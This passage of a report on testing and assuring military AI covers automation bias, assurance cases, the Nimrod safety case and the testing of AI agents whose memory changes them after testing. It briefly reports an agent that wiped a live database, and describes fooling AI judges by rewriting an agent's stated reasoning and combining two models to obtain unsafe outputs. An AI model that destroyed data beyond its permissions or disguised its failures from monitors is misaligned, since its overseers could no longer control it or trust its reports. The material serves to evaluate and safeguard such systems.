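Analysts who meet a planted error every few minutes are likely to become more suspicious than they would be in a month of flawless labels, so the exercise may understate over-reliance in service. Testers could instead plant errors rarely and without warning during ordinary duty. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and then tells the screener that the image was planted. A drone unit would need an equally dependable way to remove a planted label before anyone acted on it.

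### Experiments on automation bias

A commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks defines automation bias as the tendency to favour information from automated systems over information from other sources. Complacency is a related failure in which people stop monitoring the system. In the best-known experiments on complacency, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, people who relied heavily on automation became less vigilant and slower to notice its failures, according to Seton Hall Law's *beyond the code*.

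In those experiments, participants flew a simple simulator while automation watched the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. Complacency therefore seems to come from steady performance combined with other work, and the drone's analyst works under similar conditions when the recogniser is good.

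Professionals can also trust automation too much. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, almost all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false automated fire warning that their other instruments didn't support. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little showed the most automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more prone to automation bias.

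Many of the best-known experiments used students, civilian pilots or the general public, and the evidence from serving personnel is more mixed. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, aviators followed the automation's prompts more often when their mental workload was higher. That resembles automation bias, but using the automation more also improved their scores, by about one point for each additional 10 per cent of the time they used it. Some of what looks like bias may be sensible delegation by busy people. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare how operators respond to correct and incorrect prompts.

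Soldiers can also rely on a system too little. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes crews who reported low to moderate trust and did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. They still often achieved qualifying gunnery scores. The vehicles were early in development and completely new to the crews, so their caution may have been well calibrated.

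### The calibrated trust centre

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Kim Sablon, then the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, linked the centre to the need to decide which roles belong to people and which to machines (GovCIO Media, *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*). In April 2025, the centre published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026).

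An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey set out to measure soldiers' trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, ranging from a table-top war game to live firing with an armed drone and a four-legged robot. The researchers put body cameras and audio recorders on operators and followed units through three weeks of mock battles.

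They also wrote their own questionnaire, because existing ones came mostly from civilians or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire, staying concealed and avoiding friendly fire. The team then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in the same way, and found four groups. Three made sense: following the mission plan, negligence or danger, and comparison with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran opposite to the expected direction. The team concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed confusing items, including some that combined two questions.

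One live-fire event came close to testing calibration directly. The team divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with varying success, to see whether trust followed performance. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators finished a round of practice.

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a slide presentation (Mezzacappa, 2025), describes another of the laboratory's surveys, which asked 22 soldiers what level of confidence an AI would have to report before they would act, depending on whether the target was a person, a robot or a vehicle. This question is closer to an actual decision than a general question about trust. The answers help only if the AI's stated confidence is accurate, because a soldier who waits for 90 per cent gains little from a recogniser that reports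 99 per cent for everything.

Mezzacappa and colleagues were still collecting and analysing data when they reported in 2025. In May 2026, Barth (2026) described the laboratory as combining performance data, soldiers' opinions and physiological measurements. The laboratory's clearest published finding about trust so far is that its own questionnaire needed more work. Many suppliers' surveys have probably never been checked in a comparable way.

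### Whether operators should be the judges

If instruments are this unreliable, a force might let operators decide whether a system is trustworthy. They know the mission, live with the consequences and notice things that test plans omit. Much of the argument for this comes from Wood, who argues that the same drone could be trustworthy to a regular unit fighting a peer enemy and untrustworthy to peacekeepers, so laboratory tests can't establish trustworthiness unless they account for who will use the system and for what. Wood also thinks experienced handlers develop "gut feelings" that let them check a system quickly when there is no time for anything else.

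If operators' judgement defined trustworthiness, which is further than Wood goes, nobody could ever overtrust a system. The Patriot crews' trust in their system, for example, would have counted as appropriate until the missile hit the Tornado.

The evidence on complacency also suggests that operators' judgement is least dependable after long spells of good performance, when they feel most confident. Razin and Alexander describe simulated emergencies in which people followed robots they had already seen make dangerous mistakes. Attachment can distort judgement as well. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

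Operators don't always know which of them are prone to complacency. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored as complacency-prone on a questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. A unit that used such a questionnaire to choose its most watchful analysts might choose the wrong people.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes scoring trustworthiness with checklists that the test lead completes with the programme manager and other experts. The items include whether developers involved end users in writing the requirements and whether there are procedures for monitoring performance. This approach protects the score from operators' complacency and helps testers plan. But the score measures how carefully a team built the system, and even a careful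 team can build a recogniser that mislabels buses.

Wood's proposal is more convincing when operators get frequent feedback. Wood wants handlers to take part while the system is still in training and to try to trick it, which would show them many failures with known causes. Some experimental evidence supports this. Elin Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that students who had experienced automation failures during training checked the automation's advice more thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed wrong advice.

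Testers should therefore give operators' doubts more weight than their confidence. If a drone unit says the recogniser is useless at dusk, testers should believe there is a problem and look for it, even if the scores are good. If the unit says it trusts the recogniser, testers still need to know how many of the planted errors the unit caught.

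## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

By the end of testing, the buyer of the recogniser may have its error rate for civilian vehicles, a count of the disguised tanks it found, a proof about part of its software, and a record of how many of its wrong labels analysts accepted. These results have no common unit, so any formula that combined them into one score would depend on somebody's opinion of how much each should count. In an assurance case, the buyer has to write out that opinion as an argument that other people can check.

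### Claims, evidence and argument

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the recogniser labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military". Evidence is a result or record relevant to the claim, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, even if the test report is accurate, the argument would have to include reasons to believe that the test vehicles resemble those the drone will encounter and that the results apply to the software version on the drone.

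Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that a safety case's argument holds only in the stated operating context and under the stated assumptions. Teams often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Assumptions sit beside the claims that depend on them. A reviewer can quickly spot a claim with no evidence under it, but has to read the evidence to judge its quality.

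### A short case for the recogniser

Suppose the buyer's main claim is that, by day and at dusk in the named region, the recogniser helps analysts find military vehicles, and they report fewer than 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles as military because of its false labels. The buyer divides this claim into four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military | One error in a test of 4,750 vehicles | Traffic may differ from the test |
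| It finds at least 80 in 100 tanks disguised within stated limits | It found 88 of 100 tanks that a red team had disguised | Another team might find a better disguise |
| It withholds labels outside its operating conditions | A proof about the monitor's code | The monitor's sensors may be wrong |
| Analysts accept fewer than 1 in 5 false military labels | They accepted 6 of 60 that testers planted | Analysts may do worse on real errors |

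The argument connects these results. A false label does harm only if an analyst accepts it. The buyer therefore multiplies the false-label rate, 1 in 1,000, by the rate at which analysts accept false labels, 1 in 5, to get 1 in 5,000. The monitor keeps the recogniser within the conditions where the tests apply. The test with disguised tanks supports the part of the claim about finding military vehicles.

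The multiplication may understate the error rate because the testers planted false labels on ordinary buses and cars, which analysts recognise easily. The recogniser's own mistakes are more likely to involve vehicles that also confuse people, such as a farmer's army-surplus lorry. If analysts accept four in five of these false labels, they will report 1 in 1,250 civilian vehicles, four times the limit.

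The buyer can investigate by collecting false labels that the recogniser produced during development and showing them to analysts. If the analysts accept 14 of 40, the result supports a limit of only one in two at 95 per cent confidence, and so a main claim of 1 in 2,000. The buyer should then have a second analyst check every military label and test the pair, rather than quietly relax the claim to match. Even if the pair does well, the buyer records in the case that the 40 labels came from earlier versions of the recogniser and that the current one may make different mistakes.

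### Procedures for building a case

British defence projects must follow the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The directive covers object recognition for surveillance, so it would apply to the recogniser. Confidence in a system has to match how much people rely on it, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. The ministry declines to provide a "dependability scale". Teams must demonstrate that the system performs throughout its operating conditions, including at their edges, and behaves safely outside them.

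The directive also introduces "assurance risk", the risk that the checks will be inadequate because, for example, the requirements are imprecise or the system's behaviour is unpredictable. If that risk is too great, the project must not use AI. Where AI replaces people, a team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people it replaces, but this requires a measured human error rate, which a drone unit may not have.

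The ministry calls much of the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that AI may create safety risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It says it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the surrounding system, of which the recogniser's monitor is a modest example.

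JSP 936 sets out what teams must show but leaves them to construct the argument. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more help with the part of the argument about the learned model. Paterson and colleagues describe its six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template argument, which the team fills in with its own claims and documents.

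One worked example is a driverless car that has to recognise stop signs. Its detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of video frames taken within 80 metres of one, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. These safety requirements become a target score for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which it must also reach in specified levels of rain, fog and glare. The score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors.

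The translation is the step most likely to go wrong. A detector that made no false detections could miss 9 per cent of the signs and still score about 0.91, although the safety requirement allows only 5 per cent. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold can rarely represent safety, and require the team to show separately that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements.

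AMLAS also assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system have already found its hazards. With one tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, a new hazard emerged only during deployment. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. AMLAS mainly suits models trained on labelled examples, like the recogniser, and was not designed for language models.

Kapusta and colleagues, most of them at the Pentagon's AI office, propose a framework for assurance cases that cover the whole system and its usefulness as well as its safety. The main claim is always that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A team first divides this claim into sub-claims and decides who will review the case and how. It then tests and improves the system until the reviewers accept the case, and monitors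 and reassesses the system in service. The team can reuse evidence from existing safety, security and legal reviews, which should save it from repeating tests.

The framework sets no thresholds for performance or risk. It defines a system as "assured" once the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case. Assurance in this sense, like trust, depends on people's judgement, so a poor recogniser could count as "assured" if its reviewers were too easily satisfied. The criteria that the developers set at the start therefore matter a great deal.

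An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) organises the work by stage of development. Its ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, run from a mathematical idea to monitoring in service, and each ends with a review. The recogniser's developers could start with synthetic images at level 1 but would need real, representative footage by level 4. At level 5, they could run the new model alongside the old one without letting the new one affect decisions. The decision to deploy comes at the end of level 8.

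Level 5 also requires developers to justify their choice of test scenarios and analyse the risks of those they leave untested. This is the closest the ten steps come to an assurance case. Otherwise, the steps mostly specify when developers should produce evidence, and reviewers have to work out what it shows as a whole.

### One score instead of an argument

A commander comparing twenty programmes may prefer a single number for each to reading twenty assurance cases. Assurance cases are also hard to judge consistently. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) identifies the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a problem, since different auditors should ideally reach the same result. It adds that auditors need to be highly expert in both safety and data science.

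Combining the evidence into a single score makes systems easier to compare, but it can hide the result that matters most. Suppose a buyer rates two recognisers out of 100 on four qualities. Recogniser A gets 30 for robustness to attack because a red team hid 70 per cent of the tanks that the recogniser would otherwise have found.

| Quality | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary traffic | 99 | 88 |
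| Robustness to attack | 30 | 74 |
| Quality of the data | 93 | 75 |
| Training of analysts | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 78 | 78 |

Recognisers A and B have the same average score, although an enemy could use paint to defeat A much more easily than B. If the buyer makes accuracy count for half the total, A's score rises to 85 and B's to only 81. A's supplier could also gain a point by raising the data score from 93 to 97, without making the recogniser any harder to deceive.

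In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey set out an AI Readiness Framework that requires a system to reach a minimum standard on each of five criteria, rather than averaging them. The criteria are alignment with commanders' intentions and the law, confidence justified by testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness. If the minimum were 60 for each quality in the table, recogniser A would fail however accurate it was.

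Minimum standards are better than an average, which lets any strength offset any weakness, but somebody still has to justify them. They also take no account of how qualities affect one another, and strict minimums allow no offsetting. Careful analysts can compensate for some false military labels because they see each label before anyone acts on it. They can't compensate for missed tanks in the same way if they look only at vehicles that the recogniser has flagged. In an assurance case, the buyer has to say which strengths offset which weaknesses, and why.

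Browne and Bailey accept that an urgent need might justify fielding a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided that commanders know about the shortfall and have a plan to manage it. However, a low score on alignment or confidence should in some cases stop deployment until the developers correct the problem. Browne and Bailey's five ratings could usefully summarize an assurance case, as long as readers can trace each rating to the evidence.

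### The Nimrod safety case

An assurance case can meet every formal requirement and still miss a serious hazard. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire most likely started when fuel leaked onto hot pipes.

BAE Systems and the defence ministry's Nimrod team finished a safety case for the Nimrod only 18 months before a fire destroyed one of the aircraft. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry for the government, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per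 cent unclassified. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Thirty years of flying showed that such a fire was rare, but not that the aircraft was free of serious fire hazards. The people preparing the case treated the record as if it had already proved their conclusion, and then produced documents that agreed with it.

Anyone who writes an assurance case starts from the claim they hope to support, so they are always tempted not to look for reasons it might be false. Suppose a military vehicle recogniser has worked well in one region for two years, and a team has a month to write a case for using it in another. The team could copy the old argument, change the place names and attach the new test reports without asking whether local farmers drive army-surplus lorries, which the recogniser might mistake for military vehicles.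 Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. Templates such as theirs help a team remember what to include, but a team in a hurry can fill them in without much thought.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the judge Lord Cullen as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Haddon-Cave wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" means that the people who know and operate the system do much of the work instead of handing it all to contractors. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

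### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers try to calculate how confident a reader should be in an argument's main claim. They assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine these using a formula. Some methods use Bayesian networks, in which the probability of one statement depends on the probabilities of others. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets assessors leave part of their belief uncommitted when they lack evidence either way.

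Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA reviewed these proposals, 12 in all according to Rushby (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Researchers usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that they need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to field a critical system.

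Suppose, for example, that a formula averages assessors' confidence that each hazard in an argument is controlled. The argument lists ten hazards, and the assessors are 99 per cent sure that the designers have controlled nine of them but know that the tenth is uncontrolled. The formula gives 89 per cent confidence that the system is safe, although the assessors know that it isn't. If the team had never noticed the tenth hazard, the result would have been 99 per cent. Such a formula would not have penalised the Nimrod safety case for a danger that its writers had missed.

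Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method based on elementary probability and show that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Its tools include limits called Fréchet bounds. Suppose assessors are 95 per cent sure of each of the recogniser's four sub-claims. If they know nothing about how their doubts are related, their confidence that all four are true must lie between 80 and 95 per cent. The lower bound applies if no two sub-claims can be false together, because the four doubts of 5 per cent then add up to 20 per cent, and the upper bound applies if the sub-claims can only be false together. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

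The bounds are mathematically sound, and they show how quickly small doubts add up. With 40 sub-claims instead of four, the lower bound falls to zero. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence in all 40, assessors would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each. But assessors still have to supply the starting figures. They can't copy them from test reports, because a test's confidence level isn't the probability that the claim is true. Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't provide the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway found missing.

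Such calculations are most useful for finding where an argument is weak. If halving the doubt about analysts' behaviour raises the final figure much more than halving the doubt about the monitor, the buyer knows to test analysts' behaviour next. Using the calculations this way depends less on the exact figures than approving any system that scores above 90 per cent does.

### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

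Independent review is the usual protection against a case that merely confirms what its authors believe. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Independence is of little use unless reviewers have time to read the underlying evidence and authority to reject the case. A reviewer of the recogniser would need the test footage and the list of excluded vehicles as well as the summary.

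A record of doubts makes the reviewers' work easier. For each doubt, the team writes down what could make a claim false, what evidence would settle the matter and who has to obtain it. The hazards that the Nimrod team left open show that a list isn't enough if nobody has to act on it. Each entry should lead to new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim, or go to the person who accepts the remaining risk.

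Reviewers can also search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might not support it. One way is to assume that an accident has already happened, such as an analyst reporting a bus as a tank. The reviewers list every way this could have happened and check whether the case rules it out. Perhaps the same people labelled both the training photographs and the test footage, or the unit fitted a different camera after the tests. In one version of this approach, assessors mark a claim true or false only if they have strong knowledge either way, and otherwise mark it uncertain. This gives a commander less to compare than a percentage would, but it shows where evidence is missing.

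A search for defeaters can miss things too, and nobody can say in advance how long it should last. A buyer could test the reviewers much as testers test analysts, by planting faults in a copy of the case. If the reviewers find 12 of 15, the buyer learns something about how carefully they read, but they may do worse on faults the buyer would never have thought to plant.

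## AI agents and systems that change after testing

An assurance case describes a system as it was when testers examined it, but military AI systems seldom stay the same. The supplier may retrain a vehicle recogniser, or an engineer may connect it to a new camera. The enemy may adopt a new kind of camouflage net, which changes how the vehicles look even though the recogniser is the same. In each case, somebody could at least notice the change and ask for new tests.

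AI agents can behave differently after testing even if their model and code stay the same, because they have memory. Suppose a drone unit adds an agent that reads an image recogniser's labels, compares them with radio reports and earlier sightings, and proposes where the drone should fly next. One day the recogniser mislabels two of a farmer's lorries as military vehicles, and the agent records the farm as a military depot. For the next month, it keeps proposing flights over the farm and counts every visiting lorry as further evidence. A rule that requires new tests for each new version would not trigger a retest, because the agent's model, code and version number have not changed since it passed its tests.

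Declared changes are also coming faster. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox", in which forces buy platforms over decades while the AI models aboard need updates within days or hours. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs officials to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. It includes test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Units could then easily replace a model before a three-month test of it was finished. The memorandum argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument has some merit, since a newer model may well make fewer mistakes than the old one. But somebody has to check whether it does so on the task it will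 be used for, and 30 days leaves little time for that.

### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Richard and colleagues drew their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

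| Testers assume that | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent makes up its own sequences of actions, and two that look alike can have very different effects |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to look up |
| The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | New tools and helper agents can join after the tests |
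| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour with no declared change |
| The goal stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents pass each other free text that nobody specified |
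| A person can understand the system and step in | Speed, adaptation and sheer numbers of agents make this harder |

In one of the study's command-and-control scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of surrounding ships and aircraft. It decides for itself which radars, aircraft, sonars and allied networks to query, depending on where it finds gaps. If it overlooks a gap, it won't query anything to fill it, so the completeness of the picture depends partly on the system that testers are trying to judge. If testers change the weather and the agent responds by consulting different sources, they can't easily tell which change affected the result. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the agent's inferences mixed with real observations. Freezing the agent's memory would preserve the configuration that passed the tests, but remove the continuity between watches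 that the navy wanted.

In another scenario, an agent spends an extended period developing options for a campaign and delegates supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three helper agents. Each helper may return a sound plan, but the three plans may assume different positions and timings for the same forces. Testing the helpers separately can't reveal this conflict, because it arises only when the main agent combines the plans. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to one another. Two headquarters that give the planning agent the same problem may also receive different plans, even if neither has made a mistake. To judge the agent, a tester therefore needs to know how widely its plans vary as well as how good each one is.

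In both scenarios the test reports could be accurate and the claims well written. What fails is the argument that connects them.

### Long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it completes 20 steps without an error is

0.99²⁰ = 0.818

or about 82 per cent. Over 100 steps it falls to 37 per cent. To complete 20 steps without an error 99 per cent of the time, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time.

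An agent's errors usually aren't independent, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. If the naval agent classifies a fishing boat as a minelayer at step 3, steps 4 to 20 may follow logically from that mistake. This dependence can raise or lower the 82 per cent. Suppose testers run 100 tasks of 20 steps and 20 of the 2,000 steps are wrong. If the errors come in runs of ten, they all fall in two tasks, and 98 per cent of tasks contain no error, although the two failures are severe. If the agent instead becomes less accurate as its records grow longer, with 99 per cent accuracy for the first ten steps and 97 per cent for the last ten, it completes only 67 per cent of tasks without an error. Some agents also detect their own mistakes and recover. Testers therefore can't work out the success rate per task from the success rate per step, and have to run whole tasks.

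Testers can't check every way an agent might carry out a task. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible sequences of tool choices, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

Testing an agent on whole tasks can still give misleading results if testers grade only the final answer. The naval agent might produce a perfect picture by asking a submarine for a report, which the submarine could give only by breaking radio silence and risking detection. The drone unit's agent might propose the right road because it relied on a document that the enemy had planted and that happened to be accurate that day. Richard and colleagues list wrong tools, steps in the wrong order and irreversible side effects among the failures that such grading misses. Testers need a record of all the agent's steps, in order, and a standard for judging them.

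### Ten narrower claims

In place of broad claims about a whole agent system, Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower ones.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a stated role in a stated setting | Scenarios sampled from that setting |
| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks right | Step-by-step review of recorded runs |
| A checker compares high-consequence actions with written rules before they take effect | A verified set of rules, enforced in use |
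| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting point |
| They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Replays with one item of memory altered |
| Authorised corrections reach every part of the system that needs them in time | Tests of rollback and deletion |
| Testers have confirmed results for single agents again in the assembled group, and can explain differences | The same scenarios with the agents arranged differently |
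| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages |
| They can trace a group's failure to its origin and follow how errors spread | Planted faults |
| They can detect new abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Monitoring of the group's behaviour over time |

These claims look more achievable because each requires less than the assumption it replaces. Testers can show that a checker blocks certain actions without listing everything an agent might do, and they can measure how much the agent's behavior varies without making it behave identically every time. Civilian industries have also dealt with parts of the problem. Developers of driverless cars sample test scenarios from a car's declared operating conditions, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers agree in advance on a limited range of modifications.

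Many of these methods so far exist only in early papers, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The study inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and testing methods, without testing any agents itself. It used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It also recruited its interviewees through personal contacts.

The study's largest omission is the last assumption in the first table, that a person can supervise the agent. The ten claims address this only by testing how the agents interpret a commander's instructions. Richard and colleagues explain that assessing supervision requires experiments with people, which were outside their review. It also requires a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour to compare with an officer's reliance on the agent. Armed forces that promise to keep people in charge of their agents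 depend on this assumption, the only one for which the study offers no way to collect evidence.

### Restricting what the agent can do

The simplest protection is to limit how the agent is used. The drone unit could restrict its agent to giving advice, in one province, using five named databases. Each restriction reduces what testers have to cover. But defining the operating conditions in advance works better for self-driving cars than for armies, because road types and weather are fairly easy to describe beforehand and an enemy is not. A unit that finds the agent useful will also want to try it in the next province, which the tests did not cover.

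Engineers can place a separate program between the agent and its tools to check each action against written rules and block forbidden ones. This resembles the runtime assurance that keeps a drone from crossing a border. It works best for enforcing permissions and preventing irreversible actions. A software founder quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) said one company's agent wiped a live database, an action that is easy to forbid with a written rule.

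Rules are much weaker against actions that are usually harmless but occasionally dangerous. In another scenario from the study, an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It then proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a rule that permits the first will probably permit the second unless the rule's author foresaw this danger. A rule that the agent must follow the commander's intent would cover both cases, but no checker could enforce it.

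### Detecting change

Testers need to know how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing has changed before they can tell that the agent itself has changed. They can measure this by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and comparing the steps the agent took as well as the results. If an agent's success rate falls from 90 per cent one month to 80 per cent the next, testers need about 200 runs from each month to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Richard and colleagues cite a review which found that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

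An average success rate can also hide instability. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs across ten tasks may succeed nine times in ten on each task, or every time on nine tasks and never on the tenth. Test runs start from a memory that the testers chose, whereas an agent that has been in service for a month works from notes it wrote itself.

Drift monitoring compares a system's current inputs or behaviour with an earlier record. Most monitors track inputs, for example by checking whether images have become darker. For an agent, it makes more sense to track behaviour, including which tools it calls, in what order and how often. A monitor that counted proposed flights by location would soon show that the drone unit's agent kept proposing flights to the same farm.

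Monitors that keep updating their baseline can miss a slow decline. If an alarm sounds only when performance drops five points from one week to the next, an agent that loses one point a week can fall from 90 to 70 per cent in 20 weeks without setting it off. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed the tests, regularly run it on a sample of live inputs, and compare its outputs with those of the agent in service. The frozen copy would lack the note about the farm, which the agent saved after testing, so the two would make different proposals. The comparison would not help against a new enemy tactic, which could fool both.

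The two copies may differ because the agent in service has learned something true, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault. The study points out that, from outside, an agent that reorders its priorities because of better intelligence looks just like one that has misread its orders. Testers can investigate by replaying a recorded run with one item of memory removed. To choose the item, they need a record of where each one came from, which few deployed systems keep. Correcting the fault can be even harder. Deleting the note about the farm, for example, may leave copies in a weekly summary and in another agent's plan.

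### Retest triggers and expiry dates

A programme office can list in advance the changes that will require new tests. For the drone unit's agent, the list might include a new model, a new database, a move to another province, a reported change in enemy camouflage, and any shift in behaviour beyond a set limit. It should also include any new helper agent, even one that has passed its own tests. Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker using two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

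Nobody yet knows how large a shift in behaviour should trigger a retest, which the study lists as a primary unresolved question. A threshold set too low would halt the agent every few days until somebody switched the alarm off, while one set too high would never trigger a retest. Triggers also depend on someone noticing the event, such as an enemy introducing a new kind of net without warning.

An expiry date on an agent's test evidence would force a retest even if nobody had noticed a change in the agent. The evidence could lapse after 90 days or 5,000 tasks, whichever comes first, with a named officer responsible for renewing it or withdrawing the agent. Any such limit is partly arbitrary, and an agent that goes wrong on the second day may stay in use for another 88 days. Units at war will also want extensions. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon's board could waive an expiry rule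 unless the rule had a basis in statute.

### AI models as judges

The log of one long task may be far too long for testers to read in full, and each of 400 runs produces its own log. Testers can use another AI model to read each log and grade the steps against written criteria. On software tasks, AI judges that gather their own evidence have been nearly as reliable as human graders.

Such judges did worse in other studies. In the first benchmark that compared them with expert gradings of agents' runs, no judge performed well on every type of task. Judges also changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the criteria without altering the meaning. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' rate of false positives (failures counted as successes) by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence what the agent writes might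 exploit this to make failures pass as successes.

Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using AI judges to explore and sort runs, but advise against certifying systems on the judges' verdicts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are unsafe, and a judge flags 90 per cent of the unsafe runs and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the safe ones. It flags 90 + 495 = 585 runs, so human reviewers have 585 logs to read instead of 10,000. But the share of runs flagged, nearly 6 per cent, is far above the true unsafe rate of 1 per cent, and reviewers who read only the flagged logs would miss the ten unsafe runs that the judge passed. Experts also still need to grade a random sample of the logs, including ones the judge passed, to estimate its error rates.

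### Agent Network

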